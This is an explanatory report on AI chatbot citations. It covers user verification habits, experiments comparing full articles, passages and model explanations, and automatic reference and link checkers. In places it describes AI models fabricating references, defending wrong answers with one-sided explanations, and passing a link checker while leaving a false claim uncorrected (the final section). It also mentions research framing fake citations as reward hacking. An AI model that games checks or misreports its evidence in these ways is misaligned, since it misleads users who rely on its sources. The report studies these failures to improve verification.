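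Participants who noticed an error did not always check or correct it. Six pointed out inaccuracies but let them pass. One saw that the model had written "GPT-4" when the paper was about GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and decided that this didn't matter. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because that was the purpose of the task.

Participants usually left the chatbot to check its citations. They looked up references in Google Scholar, or opened a paper and searched it for the model's words. One found no match for "mind perception theory" but did find "mind perception". For others, this method failed because the model had rephrased the source. Some asked the model for better references, but one who did so three times received invented ones. Sources with relevant titles often did not support the point, so participants wasted time reading them. Exact quotations,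 as described earlier, would remove some of this work.

The study had 16 participants, all of whom knew they were being watched, so it can explain why people check citations but not how often they do. The participants were also trained to evaluate sources, so other users may check less.

### Citations as a substitute for checking

These findings may mean that readers treat a citation as a sign of credibility instead of checking it. Readers have learned from scholarship and journalism that writers who name their sources are usually more careful than those who don't. A human author who invents a source also risks their reputation. A language model can attach a plausible link to almost any sentence without that risk, so its citations deserve less trust than a careful author's.

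The experiments partly support this account. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, one citation raised trust as much as five did, and in Li and Aral's, a faulty link made almost no difference. In Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study, some participants found references in an academic format reassuring, while others recalled invented ones and became wary. But none of this shows that people would have checked more without citations. In Li and Aral's experiment, the people shown references spent longer on each page. To show that citations replace checking, an experiment would have to give people a search engine and count how often they looked up claims with and without citations attached.

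### Whether a few checkers protect everyone else

A more hopeful interpretation is that most readers don't need to check because a few will expose bad answers. This is how errors in newspapers and encyclopedias often come to light. Suppose that n people read the same false claim. Each has a probability c of checking it, a probability d of recognising the error after checking, and a probability q of reporting it after that. The chance that at least one person reports it is

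1 − (1 − c × d × q)ⁿ

In an invented example, 10% of readers check the citation, half of those recognise the error, and 10% of those report it. Each reader then has a 0.5% chance of reporting the error, and with 1,000 readers, the chance of at least one report is over 99%.

Chatbot conversations are usually private, so most answers have only one reader or a few. Li and Aral note that every response from a generative system is unique, although responses to the same query are similar. The protection could work better for AI summaries in search results if many people see nearly the same text. Even then, about 200 people in the example would read the false claim before anyone was likely to report it, and somebody would still have to correct it.

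None of these experiments tests whether readers who check citations protect those who don't. In Ding's study, 42% of participants given citations checked at least one, so potential checkers are fairly common. But checking random citations did not lower those participants' own trust in later answers, so there is little reason to assume that they would have warned anyone else. Journalists and researchers who audit chatbots are a better example of a few people checking for many. The public could learn from the EBU's audit how often assistants fail, but not whether a particular answer is one of the failures.

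According to The Decoder, Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can verify the sources of false claims in its AI summaries, just as they can with ordinary search results. That is true of readers who open the source, but other readers are protected only if someone else checks and passes on the result.

### When it is reasonable not to check

A reader who skips a check may still be acting sensibly. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, d the probability that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on the claim if it is wrong, and k the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

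p × d × L > k

If a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a two-minute check would reveal an error 80% of the time, the check is worthwhile only if the reader would lose more than 2 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 25 minutes, or something of equal value, from an error. Few people would lose that much from a wrong release date for a film, but a wrong drug dose could do far more harm. Several of the researchers that Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed reasoned in roughly this way. The participants in Ding's experiment had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so one would also expect them to check rarely, as they did.

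The calculation depends on p, which readers seldom know. A citation that looks the same whether or not it supports the claim does not help them estimate p, and may make them guess too low. People who know little about a subject also cannot easily judge how likely the answer is to be wrong. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions, although they did not sort the questions by how much a wrong answer would matter.

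The person who saves two minutes by not checking a reference may also not be the one harmed if the answer is wrong. References made Li and Aral's participants more willing to share answers with friends. A friend who receives the inflation answer may assume from its reference that somebody has already read the article.

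## Whether people who check find the errors

A reader who opens a source may still fail to notice that it contradicts the claim. The share of checked errors that the checker detects, d in the first section's formula, depends heavily on the form of the evidence. In one 2026 experiment, people caught about 80% of wrong answers when they saw passages from the source, and about 40% when they saw a language model's explanation.

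### Three kinds of evidence for the same answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, asked 162 members of the American public to check facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. For each article, the model had filled in five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 of its answers were right, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong ones too. About 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. One article described a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland, and the wrong answer put the study in Alberta, Canada.

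Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Each group of 54 had one kind of evidence:

- The first group had the full article, which they could scroll and search.
- The second had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and the name of its field.
- The third had an explanation by a language model of whether the answer fitted the article, but not the article itself.

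The researchers threw out responses from people who had barely opened the evidence, so the results describe people who checked.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Answers accepted as correct | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups were about equally confident. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. Someone who looked only at accuracy and speed would miss this and might well choose the explanations.

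### How many errors each group caught

The share of wrong answers that each group caught follows from these averages. The calculation is this reference's own. Let x be the share of right answers that people accepted and y the share of wrong answers that they rejected. Then

accuracy = 0.7x + 0.3y

acceptance = 0.7x + 0.3(1 − y)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

y = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

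For the explanations, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 40%.

| Evidence | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers missed, per 100 answers | Right answers rejected, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% | 8 | 6 |
| Three passages | 81% | 84% | 6 | 11 |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 98% | 18 | 1 |

The groups made similar numbers of mistakes, between 14 and 19 per 100 answers, but people with explanations made nearly all of theirs by accepting wrong answers. When Irons and colleagues compared the groups on wrong answers alone, the explanation group did significantly worse than both others, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full-article group and 1.78 compared with the passages group. The seven-point gap between the passages and full-article groups is much less certain, because each participant saw only four or five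 wrong answers.

Checking with explanations is faster, but the speed does not make up for the missed errors. At these rates, people can check about 79 answers an hour with the full article, 109 with passages or 142 with explanations. If 30% of the answers are wrong, they would catch about 17 errors with the full article, 26 with passages and 17 with explanations. These figures are rough because the researchers timed only correct judgements.

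Passages also lead people to reject more right answers, and this drawback grows as errors become rarer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people catch the same shares as before. With passages, they would catch about 40 errors but also reject about 150 right answers. With explanations, they would catch only 20 errors and reject about 18 right answers. Overall accuracy would be 95% with explanations and 84% with passages, so explanations would look better on accuracy alone even though people using them would miss most errors. Passages are still the better choice if missing an error does much more harm than taking a second look at a correct answer.

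### An advocate presented as a checker

In this experiment, the researchers prompted the model to justify why the answer was appropriate, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In effect, the experiment measured how people respond to one-sided explanations that they believe are independent checks.

For some wrong answers, the model did not follow its instructions and instead explained why the answer was wrong. The researchers kept these explanations, so participants probably caught some of the 40% by agreeing with the model. A model with neutral instructions might have exposed more errors, and one that always followed the original instructions might have exposed none. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people catch errors with AI explanations in general. It is more relevant to chatbots that defend their own answers,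 as chatbots usually do when they give reasons.

### When the model believes its own mistake

In an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, used ten passages from Wikipedia to give its own verdict on each claim, with an explanation. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

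People who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, and those who read the passages were right 73% of the time, but reading the explanations took about a minute per claim and reading the passages took two and a half. The averages again do not show a large difference that appears when the claims are split by whether the model's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
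|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they did not notice a difference.

Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 19 when the model was wrong. By this measure, explanations give higher average accuracy when the model is wrong less than about 30% (8/27) of the time. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations look more useful on average, even if people still accepted most of its remaining errors.

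Si and colleagues also tried contrastive explanations, in which the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, instead of giving a single verdict. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that the model had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. At those rates, the change would raise overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time. Contrastive explanations were also no better than the passages.

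A model asked to argue both for and against a claim can invent facts to support the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for games won. The model correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the arguments which ranking is right. In other cases, the model reached the same verdict in both arguments, which was a useful clue that it could not make a case for the opposite verdict.

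### Contradictions that give an error away

When people who had only the model's explanation overcame a wrong one, they did so in about 41% of cases by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, the model said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, which is true, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. People who also had passages relied mostly on those to overcome a wrong explanation.

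*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such contradictions in a larger experiment. It gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictitious AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half.

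People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the contradictions appeared in three particular questions that may have been easier. About 70% of people still accepted the wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers also get this clue only if the model makes a second mistake, so a model that wrote more coherently would give them fewer contradictions to find, whether or not its answers were more accurate.

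### Sources that people open and still misjudge

Kim and colleagues also varied whether the system gave three clickable sources, an explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| What came with the system's answer | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

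Sources alone helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered scores by almost nine points when the system was wrong, so people did little better than with the answer alone. Scores in the last column are low partly because of the choice of questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help.

Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When the system was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may account for some of that gap. Those who opened a source still got most of these questions wrong.

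The sources may be part of the reason. To find sources for a wrong answer, Kim and colleagues asked the search service Perplexity why the answer was correct, then randomly picked three of the pages it returned. They found the pages real, relevant and generally accurate, but a participant may have had to search a long page for one figure, or opened a page that did not contain it. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while working with ChatGPT. They checked sources in 30 cases and ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer in only four. But most of ChatGPT's first answers were right, and the participants knew a researcher was watching.

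### Help with finding and help with deciding

Irons and colleagues explain their result with earlier research on automation, which found that information-gathering systems tend to improve people's performance. Systems that recommend a decision can instead leave people less able to notice mistakes, because they stop thinking about the task and lose track of the details. A retrieved paragraph saves readers a search, but they still have to compare it with the claim. If they get an explanation that ends in a verdict, they can accept the verdict without making that comparison.

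The trust ratings fit this account. All three groups trusted their evidence about equally, but people given explanations rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the full article and 4.3 for those given passages. Participants who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers. The correlation does not establish which came first, since people who accept many answers may conclude that the system is good.

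People seem to value source documents when they are easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people a fact-checking system's verdicts and the level of certainty for each. Participants could reveal two supporting documents in the same window. They named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the verdict was right. When they also had an explanation, they used the documents less, but turned to them if the explanation seemed weak. In early trials, some people concentrated on the documents and ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. What people call useful does not show how many errors they caught, but the trials suggest that a document beside the claim gets more attention than a link to the document.

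*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an important exception to this account, from a test with questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. When the model's suggestion was wrong, people who also saw its explanation reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the suggestion. They also agreed with right suggestions more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%). Explanations by human experts helped less in both cases.

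A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT reasoning question contains what the reader needs to solve it, so the reader can follow the model's argument and find the step that fails. Readers cannot check an explanation of an article's contents this way if they cannot see the article. If this is right, a model's verdict is most dangerous when people have nothing to compare its reasons with. Even on the LSAT, however, more than half of the wrong suggestions led to wrong answers.

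### Colours that show where to look

Another approach is to tell people which parts of a text most need checking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* with 26 creative professionals, including journalists, film-makers and game designers. The participants developed climate stories with an assistant that quoted research documents. In one version, a program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak match. Clicking a quotation opened the document at that passage.

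The program's warnings were usually right. It marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and the researchers checked these by hand and found 79 faulty. The model had invented 37, credited 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not check the green ones in the same way, so the number of faulty quotations the program missed is unknown. A green quotation, like any exact quotation, may still not support the writer's point.

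Participants moved the mouse over citations about 21 times with the colours and 3.5 times without. Most of this increase came from having more to hover over, because quotations responded to the mouse only in the coloured version, where their underlines received about 95% of the hovers. People who hovered over both green underlines and yellow or red ones paid more attention to the yellow and red, which is better evidence that the colours directed people to doubtful quotations. Participants opened 2.6 documents on average with the colours and 1.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

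Trust in the assistant rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, whereas the orange highlighting in Li and Aral's search experiment lowered trust. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught the faulty quotations, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Verbal expressions of uncertainty may also prompt people to check. In a pilot with only six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*) found that people checked the source for 70% of answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that did not.

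### How far the detection rates carry over

Participants caught 74% of the errors with the article and 81% with its passages, but the conditions were favourable. They knew their task was to find errors. Nearly a third of the answers were wrong, and the session lasted about 17 minutes. A person who reviews drafts all day and finds one error in a hundred claims may stop looking closely. The researchers had also planted the errors, and some, such as moving a Scottish study to Canada, were easy to recognise once the reader found the right paragraph. A change from "may reduce" to "reduces" would be harder to catch.

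Other features of the experiment may have lowered the rates. The participants had no particular knowledge of conservation and no stake in the finished table. Irons and colleagues expect professionals who compile such data to be less willing to accept an explanation, but did not test any. The articles were also short and written for the public. In a long technical report, passages would probably save more time, but the search would be more likely to miss the relevant paragraph. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and people judged those claims less accurately.

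Passages may also be less suitable for claims that draw on several parts of a document. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy for the location and the technology. For the threats, findings and recommendations, which required a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

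People given three paragraphs accepted fewer of these longer answers than people given the full article. If an answer lists four threats and the paragraphs mention only two, a careful reader may reject a correct list. Readers could also accept a wrong answer, because the search chose paragraphs that shared words with the answer and could miss one that qualified the main finding in different words. They would then have no sign that the answer overstated the conclusion, an error Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing.

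Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of evidence together, but they gave each participant only one. Si and colleagues combined passages with an explanation, but when the model was wrong, people were no more accurate than with passages alone. Passages with a link to the full document might work better, because readers could consult the document when the passages did not settle the question. None of these experiments compared that arrangement with passages alone.

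## Automatic checkers and the correction of faulty text

In CSIRO's experiment, people who checked answers against passages took about 33 seconds per answer. At that pace, checking a report with 100 citations would take almost an hour. A program can check the whole report first and leave only the doubtful items for a person, but it also flags sound text and misses some errors. Somebody must then correct the errors, and a careless correction can make an error harder to find.

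### How a program checks a claim

An automatic checker splits a text into claims, finds evidence for each one, and flags the claims that the evidence doesn't support. Min and colleagues introduced claim-by-claim scoring in 2023 with FActScore. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports FActScore's main finding, that the share of correct facts in long answers fell from 80% for frequently mentioned subjects to 16% for rare ones.

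Whole sentences are often hard to check automatically. Suppose a guidebook gives 1871 as the opening date of the Port Ellery lighthouse, "now a popular museum", and cites the harbour authority's page for the date. A program that compares the whole sentence with the page may flag it because the page doesn't mention a museum. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes this problem and the difficulty of checking sentences that combine several claims or present a finding from a different angle than the source does. Its remedy is to restate the claim before looking for evidence, so that the program can compare it fairly with the source.

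Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, describe a checker for scientific papers that saves the expensive work for difficult cases:

1. The program splits the cited paper into paragraphs, picks the ten closest in meaning to the citing sentence, and narrows them to three.
2. A natural language inference model compares the sentence with every run of three consecutive sentences in those paragraphs. If it is more than 90% sure that one of them entails the claim, the citation passes. If it is more than 90% sure of a contradiction, the program flags the citation.
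3. If the result is unclear, the program adds the sentences before and after the citing one and tries again.
4. If the result is still unclear, a larger model gives several verdicts and the majority decides. If the majority is below 60%, the program marks the citation as undecidable and shows the passages to a person.

Stopping the check early saves work but could let some overstatements through. A checker might stop after reading three sentences in a paper's introduction that seem to prove a treatment works, and miss a paragraph near the end that limits the finding to one group of patients.

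### Matching references against databases

Checking whether a reference exists is simpler. The system described in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) first searches bibliographic databases for the exact title and first author. If that fails, it searches for similar records, and a small language model compares the reference with the best candidates. In a pilot with about 200 references, exact lookup caught about 65% of the hallucinated ones. About 80% of the references flagged by the full system were hallucinated.

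A real work may be missing from a database, so a checker that treats every gap as proof of fabrication will raise false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a checker uses three databases that each lack 10% of real works. If the gaps are independent and the checker flags a reference whenever any database lacks it, it will flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of real references. If it flags only references that all three lack, the rate falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%. The second figure is too low for obscure works, which are likely to be missing from all three.

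Some references remain doubtful after every search. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises commercial tools that label every reference either real or fake, and proposes a system with three possible verdicts. A person can then see which references the program found to be wrong and which it could not settle.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checkers on 2,889 correct references and 467 that were fabricated or contained errors, all collected from papers and public databases. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the correct references, or 48%, and the commercial checker GPTZero flagged 1,358, or 47%. The researchers' own system, which searches the web and then scholarly databases, flagged 149 correct references, or 5%, and caught 95% of the faulty ones. The researchers also found that general models did not reliably search even when told to.

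Shi and colleagues also built a test set by altering real references, and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of its 3,586 correct ones. GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references on both sets, but its false-alarm rate rose from 17% on the constructed set to 47% on the other. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, which is true of GPTZero's detection rate but not its false-alarm rate. A low false-alarm rate on clean test data therefore does not reliably predict how a checker will handle an ordinary reference list.

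### What a flag leaves the person to do

Suppose, in an invented example, that a manuscript has 60 references, 3 of them fabricated. A checker catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of real references. The average number of flags is

3 × 0.95 + 57 × 0.10 = 2.85 + 5.70 = 8.55

The checker catches nearly every fabrication, but only a third of its flags are correct (2.85 / 8.55). Real references far outnumber fabricated ones, so most flags fall on real references even though the checker wrongly flags only a small share of those.

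The checker still saves a lot of work, because looking up the flagged references takes about 43 minutes at five minutes each, compared with five hours for the whole list. Some lookups may take longer, since a real work that the databases lack is often hard to find elsewhere. But the person can't just delete everything the program flags, because that would remove about six real references along with the invented ones. There is also a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one of the three fabrications is among the 51 or so references that the program did not flag.

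If the manuscript contained no fabrications, the checker would still raise six flags, all of them wrong. An editor who sees many such manuscripts may stop taking the flags seriously.

### How reference checkers fail

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 14 kinds of faulty reference, from an invented identifier to a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. The table shows results for 1,119 references. The last column is this report's own calculation for a conference where 2% of references are hallucinated, a rate the researchers consider realistic.

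| Checker | Hallucinated references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

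Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more fabrications but did not reduce its false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, which is the mistake in the three-database example above. In a different set-up with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43.1% of real references, more than three times its rate without tools. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending the rest to a person.

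Many models also mistook recent papers for fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% in the main test, which consisted mostly of older papers. This matters because Naser and Zhao's studies both found that requests for recent work produced the most failed references. Two Claude models with later training data did much better, with false-alarm rates of 7.3% and 12.0%, possibly because they had seen those recent papers during training.

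The bottom two rows of the table are a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed the program used in both, bibtex-updater, alongside the benchmark. The program compares references with databases by fixed rules. In the last row, it settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. This avoids most of the false alarms that tool-using models raised on their own, but nobody has yet tested the combination with a checker developed independently of the benchmark.

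Whether a checker is worth using depends on how much time people have to review its flags. At the 2% rate, a conference with 1,000 submissions of 50 references each would have 1,000 hallucinated references among 50,000. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 8,450 references, about 7,550 of them wrongly. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take roughly 700 hours. An author with one manuscript can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate, because there are few flags and the author should already have the cited papers.

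Kim and colleagues treat a flag as an accusation against a named author and recommend using it only to prompt a human review. The ranking of checkers depends on what counts as a hallucination. If citing a real paper with the wrong venue or other inaccurate details does not count, bibtex-updater ranks higher alone than combined with a language model. Rewording the prompt changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

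### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can pass all these checks and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research agents, a language model judged that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support their claims. At that rate, about nine of the 57 real references in the invented manuscript would not support theirs, three times the number of fabricated references. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of claims about magnetic materials, found that 17% of the abstracts a model cited from memory contradicted the claim, compared with 5% to 7% when it could search.

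Human authors also make such mistakes. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2017 review of 15 studies that found a quotation error rate of 14.5% in scientific papers, with most of the errors being serious. The paper also notes that retracted papers pass an existence check. A program can catch them by comparing the reference list with the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries.

A checker has to read a paper to test whether it supports a claim, but many papers are behind paywalls. Li and colleagues had a language model write 6,350 false statements about 254 published papers, such as claims that turned a correlation into a cause. Another model and human experts then checked the statements. Li and colleagues tested checkers with and without the full text of the papers. The table gives the percentage of false citations that each model detected and correctly explained.

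| Model | Full text, model alone | Full text, BibAgent | No full text, model with web search | No full text, BibAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 98.8% | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 94.8% | 22.1% | 66.5% |

Paywalls probably hinder checkers more than the table shows, because the test without full text included only the 3,810 errors that a reader could expose from a single passage. All the scores also overstate the checkers' reliability, since a checker had three attempts and needed only one success. A checker that succeeds half the time would score 87.5% under that rule if its attempts were independent. Every citation in the test was false, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

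When BibAgent can't read a paper, it relies on what later authors wrote about it. It collects open-access papers that cite the same work, groups their descriptions into statements, and gives each statement j a weight γ_j based on how often the citing papers are themselves cited and on the standing of their journals. The weights add up to 1. Each statement's vote v_j is +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total is

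V = Σ v_j × γ_j

The citation passes if V is above 0.3, and the program flags it if V is below −0.3. If statements with 70% of the weight support the claim and the rest contradict it, V is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the citation passes.

Scientists sometimes copy a misquotation from one another, and this method would then confirm the mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could reproduce shared misconceptions and favour prestigious journals. It gives no verdict when fewer than six papers are available. The benchmark used highly cited articles from leading journals, so the program would probably fail to reach a verdict much more often on ordinary paywalled papers.

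Paywalls can distort research on citations too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that medical citations point disproportionately to publishers that block automatic access. Its main analysis excludes an answer if the checker can't open any of the cited sources, so blocked access creates missing data. A low error rate among the citations a program could open does not show that the others are sound.

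### Dead and invented links

For web pages, a checker can request the address. Rao and colleagues did this for the links that ten commercial systems, mostly 2024 and 2025 models, gave when answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If a request returned an error or failed to connect, they counted the link as non-resolving. They made an exception for the error code that websites use to refuse access, because the page usually still exists. They then looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, and they classified the link as stale. Otherwise, they classified it as hallucinated.

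| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

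By this definition, the ten systems hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models, with combined rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But they tested only two such agents. Gemini's accounts for the entire difference, and OpenAI's had a lower rate than most of the search models.

The researchers call their estimates of hallucinated links lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it counts as hallucinated. Any link that returns a working page counts as good, whatever the page contains.

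A second test used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. In it, 9.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not resolve, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The researchers took these links from the records of the models' search tools, so some may be search results that the models never cited in their answers.

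### Letting a model correct its own links

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a tool called urlhealth, which reports whether a link is live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated or unknown. The models answered 435 of the expert questions and could replace bad links before finishing. This is what happened to their links:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
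| Non-resolving without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Non-resolving with the tool, as reported | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Dead but archived, with the tool | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Probably hallucinated, with the tool | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unknown, with the tool | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |

The tool reduced non-resolving links, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The paper reports that they fell by a factor of between 6 and 79, to under 1% for every model. Those figures don't match the paper's own breakdown, in which dead and probably hallucinated links total 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. By that count, the links fell by a factor of about 7 to 10.

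Most of the unknown links lead to pages that block automatic visits. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links from the original answers in a full browser, 11% were dead. If the share is the same after correction, another 1% to 2% of all links would be dead.

The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of the model's links were still not live.

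### Revising the claim

RARR, the system from 2022 that attaches sources to existing text, also tries to correct the text. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with a passage that says people's noses switch between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes questions about every part of the passage, including "How often do your nostrils switch?"
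2. The system searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant extract. Here the extract reports a small study that put the interval at about two hours.
3. The model states what answer the passage implies and what answer the extract implies, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words at fault and rewrites them. It changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest of the passage alone.

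The instruction to change as little as possible prevents an easy way to cheat. An editor could make any passage perfectly attributable by replacing it with the text of a web page. Gao and colleagues therefore also score preservation:

preservation = 1 − (character edits / original length)

The score can't fall below zero, and it is zero if the revision doesn't preserve the passage's original intent. Changing 10 characters in a 200-character passage gives 0.95, while replacing the whole passage gives 0.

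RARR also rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or half the length of the text. This prevents needless rewriting, but it means RARR cannot delete a false sentence longer than 50 characters. RARR may also replace a correct figure with a wrong one if the extract is wrong. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" because agreement with a source doesn't make a claim true.

GenAudit, a tool from 2024, leaves the decision to a person. It compares an answer with the document it should be based on, proposes to revise or remove unsupported claims, and shows the evidence for supported ones. A proposed edit implies that a claim is wrong, and readers may accept that judgement too easily, as they did with model explanations in the previous section. Displaying the source beside the edit at least lets them check it. *RefLens*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, shows users exact passages from the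 cited papers for the same purpose. The 35 participants in their study rated the system highly for value and trust, but such ratings don't measure how many errors people catch.

### Repairing the citation without the claim

A model can satisfy a link checker and still leave a false claim uncorrected. Suppose a draft cites a dead link for the false claim that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1868, and the checker flags the link. If the model searches for the sentence as written, it may cite the travel blog from the earlier example, which has the same mistake. The citation now passes both tests, because the link works and the blog supports the sentence, but the date is still wrong. Replacing the dead link also removes a reason for the reader to doubt the date.

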